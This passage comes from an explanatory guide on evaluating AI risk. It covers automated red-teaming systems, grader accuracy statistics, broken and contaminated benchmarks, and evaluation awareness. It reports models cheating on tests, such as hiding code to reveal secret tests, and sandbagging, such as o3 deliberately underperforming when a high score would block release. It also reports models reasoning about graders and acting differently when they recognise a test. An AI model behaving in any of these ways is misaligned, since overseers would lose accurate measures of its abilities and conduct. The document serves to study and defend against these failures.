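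By 2025, systems could choose among many attack methods and add new ones. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two agents. One searches recent research for attack methods, implements the promising ones and tests them. The other selects methods for each test case and records which combinations have worked. A judge scores the target's answers, and a separate check replaces attempts that no longer test for the original harm.

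On 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, AutoRedTeamer succeeded 82% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, 69% against GPT-4o, 96% against Mixtral 8x7B and 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier system, did better on GPT-4o, at 76%, but it needed about 60,000 model calls in preparation, while AutoRedTeamer needed 82. Zhou and colleagues had tried out new attacks on part of HarmBench beforehand, which may have favoured AutoRedTeamer.

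The target models are old now, but the Claude result is still useful. None of the four rival systems that refine or search for attacks succeeded against Claude more than 5% of the time, so a developer who had used only those systems would have thought the model almost immune to attack.

CART, published in September 2026, focuses more on choosing what to try next. Each round begins with a summary of earlier results. The program picks a category of risk and a general approach, and may fetch a related case from a library of 4,090. The attacking model then writes a new attempt and a description of the safe response. The target answers or acts, and a judge model decides whether it failed and how seriously. The program saves the full record, including the source of the idea, and starts the next round.

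Much of the budget goes to categories chosen by Thompson sampling. For each category, the program draws a random number from the Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, where *n* is the number of tests so far and *f* the number of failures. It then tests the category with the highest draw. The draw averages about 0.59 for a category with 12 failures in 20 tests and about 0.14 for one with 2 in 20. For an untested category, the draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the program still chooses such categories fairly often. To avoid the repetition that Perez and colleagues saw, CART requires each attempt to differ from recent ones in features such as setting, language or format.

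In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and varied the models that attacked and judged it. Replaying the stored prompts unchanged gave failure rates from 0% to 5.5%. Adaptive testing gave rates from 8.1% to 77%, and most of the variation came from the choice of attacker. Averaged over the seven judges, the rate was 57.8% when GPT-5.5 wrote the attacks and 12.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did.

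The researchers warn against reading these rates as estimates of how often a model fails in use, because the program is designed to return to weak spots. Automated red teaming can show that a failure exists by producing an example. If it finds no failures, the attacker may have been too weak to expose them. To compare two versions of a model, a team should use the same attacker, judge and budget for both, and replay the stored failures separately.

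An adaptive run can produce hundreds of failures, so someone has to decide which to examine first. CART combines four ratings into a priority score. In the published experiments, severity counts for 35% of the score, the reach of the damage for 25%, and reproducibility and the judge's confidence for 20% each. A failure with the highest severity (5), limited reach (2), good reproducibility (4) and 90% confidence scores 3.95 out of 5, below the 4.2 required for top priority. This scoring may suit a consumer product, and users can change the weights, but a team looking for catastrophic risks should send every failure of the highest severity to a person, whatever its total score.

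Another system, *AutoRISE* (2026), revises the program that produces the attacks. An agent edits the code, runs it on a fixed budget, and keeps or reverses the edit based on a score that rewards variety and coverage as well as attack success.

### Turning human findings into automated tests

A failure that a person has already found is often the best starting point for an automated test. OpenAI asks its red teamers to record each failure in a standard form, usually with the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. According to Ahmad and colleagues, staff then decide whether the answer breaks an existing rule. If no rule covers it, they have to write one or decide how the model should behave, because scoring requires a definition of failure.

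For DALL·E 3, open-ended red teaming had exposed weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI chose some of these areas for automated testing and used GPT-4 to generate a larger set of prompts from the red teamers' prompts. In ChatGPT, a language model rewrites each user's request before DALL·E 3 generates an image. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused the forbidden requests or rewritten them enough to comply with the rules.

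This test was quick because it could judge text without generating an image. It therefore covered only one layer of protection, and an acceptable description can still produce an unacceptable image. Other OpenAI tests scored the finished images. The prompts for these tests came from early users, whose requests showed what people really ask for, and from GPT-4, which wrote prompts on subjects where real examples were scarce.

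A small set of known hard cases can reveal improvements that a general test set misses. One set OpenAI used to develop its filter for sexual images contained 64 pictures, many of them objectionable only in a small area. The original filter caught one of them and the final version caught 50, while the detection rate on a general set of images hardly changed.

Human testers can also lead developers to build a different kind of test by discovering a behavior to measure, which can matter more than the prompts that revealed it. When red teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, OpenAI built evaluations of whether it could disguise a message that another model could read. After testers heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice, the company developed a check for any departure from the approved voice.

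Expanding seeds has a limit. A model that rewrites 50 prompts a hundred times produces 5,000 prompts, but they still contain roughly 50 ideas.

### A refusal test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to test whether a chatbot helps with phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords by posing as someone they trust. The developer tests the claim that, with its release safeguards on, the chatbot gives usable help in fewer than 1% of attempts with the kinds of request that the company's red teamers know about. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

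A fraud specialist collects 60 harmful requests from red-team records and writes a harmless partner for each. If the harmful request is for a message that impersonates a bank, the partner might be a request for a notice teaching the bank's customers to recognise such messages. A language model writes nine variants of each of the 120 requests, changing the tone, language and supposed purpose. The specialist checks that no variant has changed from harmful to harmless or vice versa. With the originals, that makes 1,200 prompts. The program sends each prompt five times to the model being tested, because its answers can vary, and collects 6,000 answers.

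The environment is the finished chatbot, with the same filters and standing instructions that users will get. Elicitation is limited to the disguises in the variants, because the test measures what a user could obtain through the product.

For a harmful request, the model fails if its answer contains something a fraudster could use with little further work, even if the answer opens with a refusal. A vague reply does not count as a failure just because it never explicitly refuses. For a harmless request, the model fails if it withholds what the user asked for. A model grader applies these rules and passes unclear cases to the specialist. Before the team relies on the grader, the specialist independently scores 300 answers and compares the results with the grader's. The team also runs the test on an older model with weak safeguards to confirm that the test can detect failures.

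| Work (illustrative) | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the pairs | 60 pairs at 15 minutes each | $1,500 |
| Checking the variants | 1,080 at 1 minute each | $1,800 |
| Checking the grader before first use | 300 answers at 2 minutes each | $1,000 |
| Generating the answers, every run | 6,000 answers | $81 |
| Grading the answers, every run | 6,000 answers | $45 |
| Checking a sample, every run | 100 answers at 2 minutes each | $333 |

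The specialist costs $100 an hour. Model use costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, where tokens are the word fragments providers use to measure text. At these rates, building the test costs $4,300 and each run costs $459, most of it for the human check. Reading all 6,000 answers by hand would take the specialist 200 hours and cost $20,000 each time the model changed.

Now suppose that 45 of the 3,000 answers to harmful requests are failures, a rate of 1.5%. If every answer were independent, the 95% range would be about 1.1% to 1.9%, and the developer could reject the claim that the rate is below 1%. But the answers come in groups of 50 that share a seed. If all 45 failures came from four seeds, with 20, 12, 8 and 5 failures, treating the seeds as the independent units gives a range of about 0% to 3.1%. The developer has then found four real weaknesses but still can't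 tell whether the overall rate is below 1%.

More repeats would barely narrow that range, because they would measure the same 60 seeds more precisely. Four times as many seeds would roughly halve it. In the meantime, the developer should fix the four weaknesses and then check the harmless partners again, because the easiest fix is to refuse anything that mentions a bank, which would block harmless requests too.

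The team stores the 1,200 prompts, the answers and the grader's exact version, and reruns the set on each new model. It also marks the prompts that the model failed as regression tests. One rerun costs as much as about four and a half hours of the specialist's time, which is a better use of the money once reruns no longer reveal any problems. If the specialist discovers a new disguise in that time, the team adds it as seed 61, along with its harmless counterpart.

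## Checking whether an automated evaluation measures the risk

An automated evaluation can run without errors and still give misleading results. The scorer may mistake harmless answers for harmful ones, some tasks may be impossible, or the model may be able to do much more than it did in the test. To find such problems, a team checks the scorer first, then the tasks, then the elicitation (how well the test draws out the model's abilities), and finally whether the score tracks the harm in the threat scenario. This order saves work because the team can't tell whether a better prompt helps while the scorer is still marking good answers as failures.

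### The scorer

To check a model grader, people label a sample of answers as harmful or harmless without seeing the grader's labels, and the team compares the two sets. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it does not flag. For example, if a sample has 100 harmful and 900 harmless answers, and the grader flags 85 of the harmful ones and does not flag 882 of the harmless ones, its sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity is 0.98.

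| People's label | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The grader agrees with people on 967 answers, or 96.7%. That is less impressive than it looks, because a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 900. Cohen's kappa allows for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

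People label 10% of the answers harmful, and the grader flags 10.3%. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would still label about 1.0% of answers harmful and 80.7% harmless, so chance agreement is about 81.8%. With an observed agreement of 96.7%, kappa is (0.967 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.818), or 0.82. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a grader that never flags anything.

Kappa also depends on how common harmful answers are. If only 2.4% of the answers were harmful, a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a kappa of about 0.63. Kappas from different samples may therefore differ even when the graders are equally good, which is one reason to report sensitivity and specificity as well.

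### Correcting the measured rate

Once a team knows how often the grader errs, it can estimate the true rate of harmful answers. The grader flags some answers that are harmful and some that are not, so:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

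Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an automated grader flags 4% of answers as harmful, with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.98. The true rate of harmful answers is (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.85 − 0.02), or about 2.4%. In 10,000 answers, about 241 are harmful, of which the grader flags 205 and misses 36. It also flags about 195 harmless answers, so nearly half of its 400 flags are false alarms.

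If specificity is 0.97, the true rate is 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%, so a drop of one percentage point halves the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 0.85 to 0.75 only raises the original estimate to 2.7%. At a specificity of 0.96, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. A negative result means the estimates are off or the grader behaves differently on the new answers.

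For rare harms, a team has to know the grader's specificity very precisely. If a specialist checks 300 harmless answers and the grader got 294 of them right, the 95% range for specificity is about 0.957 to 0.991. If the grader flags 4% of answers in the evaluation, the true rate of harmful answers could be anything from zero to about 3.7%.

Sensitivity is also difficult to estimate, because few answers are harmful. If 2.4% are, a random sample of 300 contains only about seven. Teams can find more by sampling flagged answers heavily, but the harmful answers the grader missed are all among those it passed. In the example, they make up 36 of the 9,600 passed answers. A check of 150 passed answers would more often than not include none of them, and the grader would seem to miss nothing. The team can add answers already known to be harmful, for instance from an older model with weak safeguards,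 but these may be blatant and easy to catch. The team should also include subtle ones written by specialists and report the sensitivity for them separately.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new model's answers as on the labelled sample. A new model may write differently, so people need to label some of its answers too.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using several graders or sets of criteria, and prediction-powered inference. In the simplest form of this technique, the team scores every answer with the grader, has people label a random sample, and adjusts the overall rate by the average difference between the grader's scores and the human labels in that sample. If the grader flags 20 answers in a sample of 500 and people find 12 harmful, the team subtracts 8/500, or 1.6 percentage points,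 so an overall flagged rate of 4% becomes 2.4%. The team doesn't need to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately.

### How reliable model graders are

Model graders agree well with people when the harm is explicit. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tests models with persuasive attacks in Indian languages, kappa between the grader and human labellers was 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. These figures are for a choice between safe and unsafe, and agreement was lower on a five-point severity scale.

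*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether answers gave operationally useful harmful content. A person labelled 185 answers in English, Chinese or a mixture of languages without seeing the grader's labels, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.86. The researchers also tried a program that searched for set phrases. It flagged fewer than 1% of answers as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones, so using it instead of the model grader would have made the tested models seem almost harmless.

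Even in that study, two model graders agreed on 95.2% of answers about unsafe content, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. Most answers were safe, so the graders would often have agreed by chance.

Automated graders do worse when judging harm takes professional expertise. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a grader with two experts on 100 conversations between a client and an AI counsellor. The grader agreed with the experts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39, probably because most of the conversations were harmful. If the grader and an expert each called 85% of them harmful, they would agree on 74.5% by chance, and agreement of 84% would give a kappa of about 0.37. A developer that saw only the 84% would trust the grader too much.

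*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising violence and other explicit harm. Different graders also gave contrasting verdicts on the same text. Part of the difficulty may be that these graders had no reference answer, while the grader that reached a kappa of 0.86 was shown the harmful behaviour that the request was meant to produce. Bad financial advice can also read like good advice to anyone who doesn't know the rules.

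A team should test its grader separately on each kind of harm, because a grader that does well on threats and insults may still fail to recognise a workable laboratory protocol.

### When people disagree

People sometimes disagree about what is harmful, so there isn't always an undisputed label to check a grader against. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two model graders rated 80 examples. The graders agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.71 for the tested models' written reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers. This supports using a model grader in place of one more human rater. However, people and graders could agree and still be wrong, and 80 examples are too few to reveal rare mistakes.

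*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which covers models that process sound and images, compared the majority vote of five model graders with that of three people on 500 samples. Agreement between the two votes, measured by kappa, was lowest for the label "harmful", at 0.78, while agreement among the people was 0.84. The researchers attribute most disagreements between graders and people to ambiguous cases.

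Errors in human labels matter most when harm is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the labellers find them all but also mislabel 2% of the harmless ones. They will then label 396 answers harmful. A perfect grader flags only the 200, so its sensitivity measured against these labels will appear to be about 0.5.

At least two people should label the sample of answers independently, and the team should look at why they disagree. If the written definition is vague, the team can rewrite it and have the answers labelled again. If one labeller has expertise that the others lack, the team should not settle the disagreement by majority vote, because two generalists could outvote the only biologist who sees that a protocol would work.

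Specialists will still disagree about some answers. If two of them agree that 12 of 400 answers are harmful and disagree about another 8, the team can report a range of 3% to 5%. If the result would pass at one end of that range and fail at the other, somebody has to decide what counts as harm before anyone debates the grader's accuracy.

### Broken tasks and leaked answers

A good scorer can't make up for a task that has the wrong answer built into it. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024 and used to track progress under its Preparedness Framework. For each problem, the model receives a real bug report and the software as it stood at the time. It writes a fix, and hidden tests check it.

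Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%).

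In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the task description. One test passed only if a function was named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work outside the task. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

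The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and those are the most likely to have broken tests. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed these and solved every other problem would score 83.6%, which would not trigger a warning threshold set at 85%.

Broken tasks can hide a dangerous ability. If a cyber test rejects a working attack because the model took an unexpected route, the model looks weaker than it is. Loose tests and leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is. People will usually investigate a falsely high score but may be reassured by a falsely low one, so a team should be especially careful to review the tasks that its models fail.

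Contamination means that a model has seen test material during training. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one problem, the tests required a parameter that the task did not mention, so a solution based only on the task description would have failed. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

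OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models to see how far the problem went. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns on each task and could change its approach between them. Because it had the answers, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. For at least some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the task's exact wording. Gemini supplied details of both when given only a task's identification number.

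OpenAI recommended a newer set of tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The true total could be higher, because people did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

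The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass, while the agents judged this to be the main fault in only 4.1%. Models are useful for finding suspicious tasks, but this gap is a good reason to have people make the final check. Some models also copied solutions from the software's recorded history, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set for this reason.

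If a model reproduces a published attack from memory in a test of dangerous abilities, this doesn't prove that it could find a new one. But it could still give the old attack to someone who would not have found it, and that may be the harm the test is meant to measure. In a refusal test, contamination can make a model look safer than it is, because a model trained on the test's phishing requests may refuse those exact requests and still help with slightly different ones.

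A team can reduce contamination by keeping its tasks private and cutting off internet access during the test. It can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every test file. Developers can then filter out files that contain the string before training, and testers can check whether a model can reproduce it. According to DCOD's French-language article *Agents IA* (2026), NIST recommends canary strings in its draft guidance. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have been trained on copies of the tasks that lacked it. To check for this, specialists can write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, and the team can see whether the model does much worse on them.

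NIST has also begun testing models on private data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service in which model developers receive their results but cannot train on the test data. The service starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety. Its design may also be useful for risk tests.

### How to count cheating

A model may also get a high score by exploiting the test itself. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating:

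| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

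When a model cheats on a task, METR normally counts the attempt as a failure. This puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But the model might also have been able to solve the task properly, so this lowest figure may understate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for answers it got by cheating. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. These two methods give higher figures, but Transformer also reports that the tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, so both figures are extrapolations well beyond anything the model attempted.

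METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

A team should choose its scoring rule before it sees the results, then report how they would change under other rules. If the difference is large, the team should close the loopholes that allow cheating and rerun the affected tasks. METR thinks the wording of instructions can also influence how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may help. The right scoring rule also depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. Extracting hidden files is weak evidence of a model's skill in ordinary programming, but it may be relevant evidence of its ability to break into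 systems.

All of this concerns cheating that someone noticed, and undetected cheating counts as success. Many teams use a model to search the transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, for cheating. That model needs its own labelled sample to estimate its sensitivity and specificity.

### The elicitation gap

A model that completes a sound task without cheating can do that task under the conditions of the test, but a failure shows only that this attempt did not work. The model might have succeeded with a different prompt, a better tool or another hour. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, provided that the team has ruled out contamination, cheating and scoring errors, which can all inflate the score.

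The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on an evaluation and what a determined user could get from the model. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require knowing the best possible elicitation method. Teams estimate it by putting more effort into several elicitation methods and seeing how much the score rises.

Evaluators first need to check that the model is running correctly. A service may run it with less precise numbers to save memory, or format the prompts incorrectly, and either can lower the model's performance without an error message. The International Network recommends running a few tasks and comparing the results with the developer's published scores.

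The next step is to read the failures. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, refuses 20, loses 15 to crashed tools or badly formatted answers, and tries but fails the other 35. Its reported score would be 30%, but it would be 65% if the model could do all the tasks it refused or lost to technical faults. The team should fix the faults and repeat those tasks with a version that does not refuse. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently one with its safeguards removed, and access to the model's unedited reasoning.

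Small changes in wording can also affect results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Agents often coped well with real technical faults but failed when a request was reworded. Their results also varied when they repeated a task under identical conditions. Running each task once with one prompt can therefore miss an ability that a patient user would find.

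The team can then give the model more time to reason, more attempts and better tools, and plot the score against the budget. If the score rises from 20% to 28% and then to 36% with each doubling of the budget, 36% is not the limit. If it stays near 36% after several more doublings, extra budget alone probably won't help. DCOD describes an agent test limited to 500,000 weighted tokens. Such a cap makes comparisons between models fairer, but a well-funded attacker could exceed it.

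Another good check is to ask a second team, which has not seen the first team's methods, to get the highest score it can. If the second team adds 15 points in a week, the first score was far below what the model can do. The developer can also train the model further on the skill being tested, which is a stronger test than any prompt but requires time and access to the weights.

The International Network suggests dividing tasks into three sets that do not overlap, so that evaluators don't score a model on the tasks they used to adjust their methods. Its rule of thumb is to explore with two to five tasks, adjust the methods on 70% to 80% of the rest, and keep the other 20% to 30% for the final score. These shares are awkward for a small test, since a set of 50 tasks would leave only about 10 to 15 for the final score. It is better to write more tasks or borrow similar ones for the adjustment.

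A score that has stopped rising shows only the most that the methods tried can get from the model. People may discover better methods after release, and a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability. A developer can report how hard it tried to raise the score and how much each extra effort added, but it cannot honestly say that the model is incapable.

### Whether the score tracks the harm

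A test can have an accurate grader, sound tasks and thorough elicitation, and still measure something other than the risk. The International Network asks evaluators to state whether a test measures the ability directly, is related to it in theory, or predicts a real outcome. For example, having a model break into a copy of a corporate network is close to a direct measure, while having it answer questions about virology is at best related in theory.

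A simple way to start is to compare the scores of groups whose ability is already known. If experienced laboratory biologists score no higher on a test of practical laboratory skill than students who have only read the textbooks, the test probably measures textbook knowledge instead. A small, old model that nobody considers dangerous should also do badly. If it does well, the test is too easy or its answers have leaked.

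Comparing the automated score with a slower, more direct measurement, such as an uplift trial or an expert's attempt to use the model for the task, is more convincing. This requires testing several models both ways. Newer models do better on almost everything, so scores on two unrelated tests will rise together, which can make the automated test look more accurate than it is. Comparing two models with similar general ability but very different scores on the automated test is more informative. If the model with the higher score also gives people more help in the direct measurement, the automated test is measuring something specific to the risk.

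An average score can also leave out reliability. The Princeton University researchers found that between early 2024 and late 2025, models became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable. By their definition, a reliable model is consistent, robust to small changes and able to recognise its own likely errors. How much reliability matters depends on the threat, so the same score could understate the cyber risk and overstate the biological risk. Someone attacking a computer can often retry as soon as an attempt fails, so an unreliable model may be almost as dangerous as a reliable one. A novice in a laboratory, however, may waste weeks because of one wrong instruction and never learn which one it was.

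If nobody has made a direct comparison, the developer should draw conclusions only about what the test covered, for example, "The model answered 40% of our troubleshooting questions."

### What an evaluation report should disclose

NIST's voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers how to choose a test, run it, and analyse and report the results. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft recommends documenting the test's settings, looking at results for individual tasks as well as averages, and qualifying claims. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The International Network's advice builds on the draft and adds detail on elicitation.

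Full publication is not always wise. Public tasks soon become training data, and transcripts of a biological test may contain the information that the developer is trying to protect. The developer can publish a few examples and let outside evaluators examine the rest in private. With that exception, a report on a risk evaluation should disclose:

- the exact claim, what it leaves out, and which decision depends on it
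- where the tasks came from, who checked them, how many were broken, and what the team did to detect contamination
- the model version, the service that ran it, and which safeguards were on
- the prompts, tools, internet access, reasoning effort, budget and number of attempts, including settings that the team tried and abandoned
- how much the score rose with extra elicitation, and whether it was still rising when the team stopped
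- the grader's version and criteria, the size of the human-labelled sample, its sensitivity, specificity and kappa, and how far the labellers agreed with one another
- the flagged rate and the corrected rate, each with its uncertainty
- how the team counted cheating, refusals and crashed runs, how many of each there were, and what the result would be under other rules
- results for each task and repeated run, including the worst failures
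- any signs that the model recognised the test
- the evidence that the score is related to the harm, or a plain statement that there is none

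## Checking whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use

A test result can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and acts differently as a result. It may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

### What each fault undermines

When a model behaves better in tests than in use, the tests are weaker evidence of how it tends to behave. If an agent leaves confidential files alone because it expects a grader to check, the developer learns little about how often it would open them in an office. Test results for trained refusals have the same weakness. Results for a filter that runs outside the model are less affected, because the filter works whether or not the model cooperates.

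A model that sandbags, or fails on purpose, can score below its true capability. A low score therefore may not justify the claim that the model is below a capability threshold. A genuine high score is still evidence of capability, because a model can't solve a hard problem by pretending.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. An agent that believes a network is simulated may attack it because it expects to do no real damage. The test will then overstate the risk, unless the agent would also mistake a real network for a simulation.

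Fixed automated tests are the easiest for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the records from each of six groups of conventional evaluations. The cues in its reasoning were obvious ones, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It recognised private tests about as easily as public ones. Keeping tasks secret therefore does not disguise them, though it does help against contamination. Unlike a fixed test, a human tester can change approach when an answer looks rehearsed.

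### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The researchers asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it arose from a genuine need, and averaged the answers into a score. The main result is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen test transcript higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on how well models spot tests unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

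Unprompted awareness can grow during training that has nothing to do with safety tests. In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, followed part of the training of OpenAI's o3. This training rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, reports that the share of safety-test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in capability tests. In both kinds of test, however, the model reasoned more often about how someone would grade, reward or monitor its work, a broader habit that OpenAI calls metagaming. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. OpenAI suspects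 that metagaming increased because thinking about the grader helps the model earn rewards.

Later training may hide metagaming without removing it. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of the earlier training to 2.7% at o3's release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about metagaming.

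The 2026 system cards report the same problem in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes findings from Apollo, which saw written evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized".

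Counting the remarks a model makes in its reasoning about being tested gives only a minimum for how often it is aware of the test. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can also look for awareness that it doesn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company found internal signs of such awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another Anthropic card, argues that the company still underestimates awareness. It also notes that many of the graders come from the same family of models as the one under test, so they may share its assumptions.

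### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A team can check this by telling the model that it is being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to every prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced bias in almost all the models tested. Any developer can easily repeat the comparison with its own tasks. A large difference means the original result depended on what the model believed about its situation. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test even without the added sentence.

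Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage reporting modest increases in some misconduct, notably cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore be somewhat less safe in use than in tests. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation, that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested. If so, it would do the same with real users.

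Other results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly, and other work on openly available models in which similar changes had little effect. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't use a correction factor from another study. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

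To look for sandbagging, a team can give the model a reason to fail and then reverse it. In one test from the o3 study, the instructions stated that a score above a set level would block the model's release. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% at the end of its ability training. The model had mentioned being evaluated more often as that training progressed, but not in a version of the test where a *low* score would block release. If a model scores much better when failure brings no advantage, its lower score is not a fair measure of its ability. A model could still hide sandbagging by underperforming consistently, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, when instructed to, GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being detected.

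### More realistic tasks and deployment simulation

The most obvious remedy is to make tests look like real work. A team can start from the record of an actual job, keep its clutter and unfinished files, and insert the risk where it might plausibly arise. The team then asks a model to tell the finished test apart from real records, reads its reasons, removes the clues it found, and repeats. This takes patience, and each new model may notice something the last one missed.

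Deployment simulation tests a new model on real conversations instead of invented situations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation just after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply in a copy of the product's environment. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Graders with fixed instructions then count cases of the known kinds, and the resulting rates are forecasts of how often each kind will occur after release. The same graders later score the released model's conversations, so the developer can check the forecasts.

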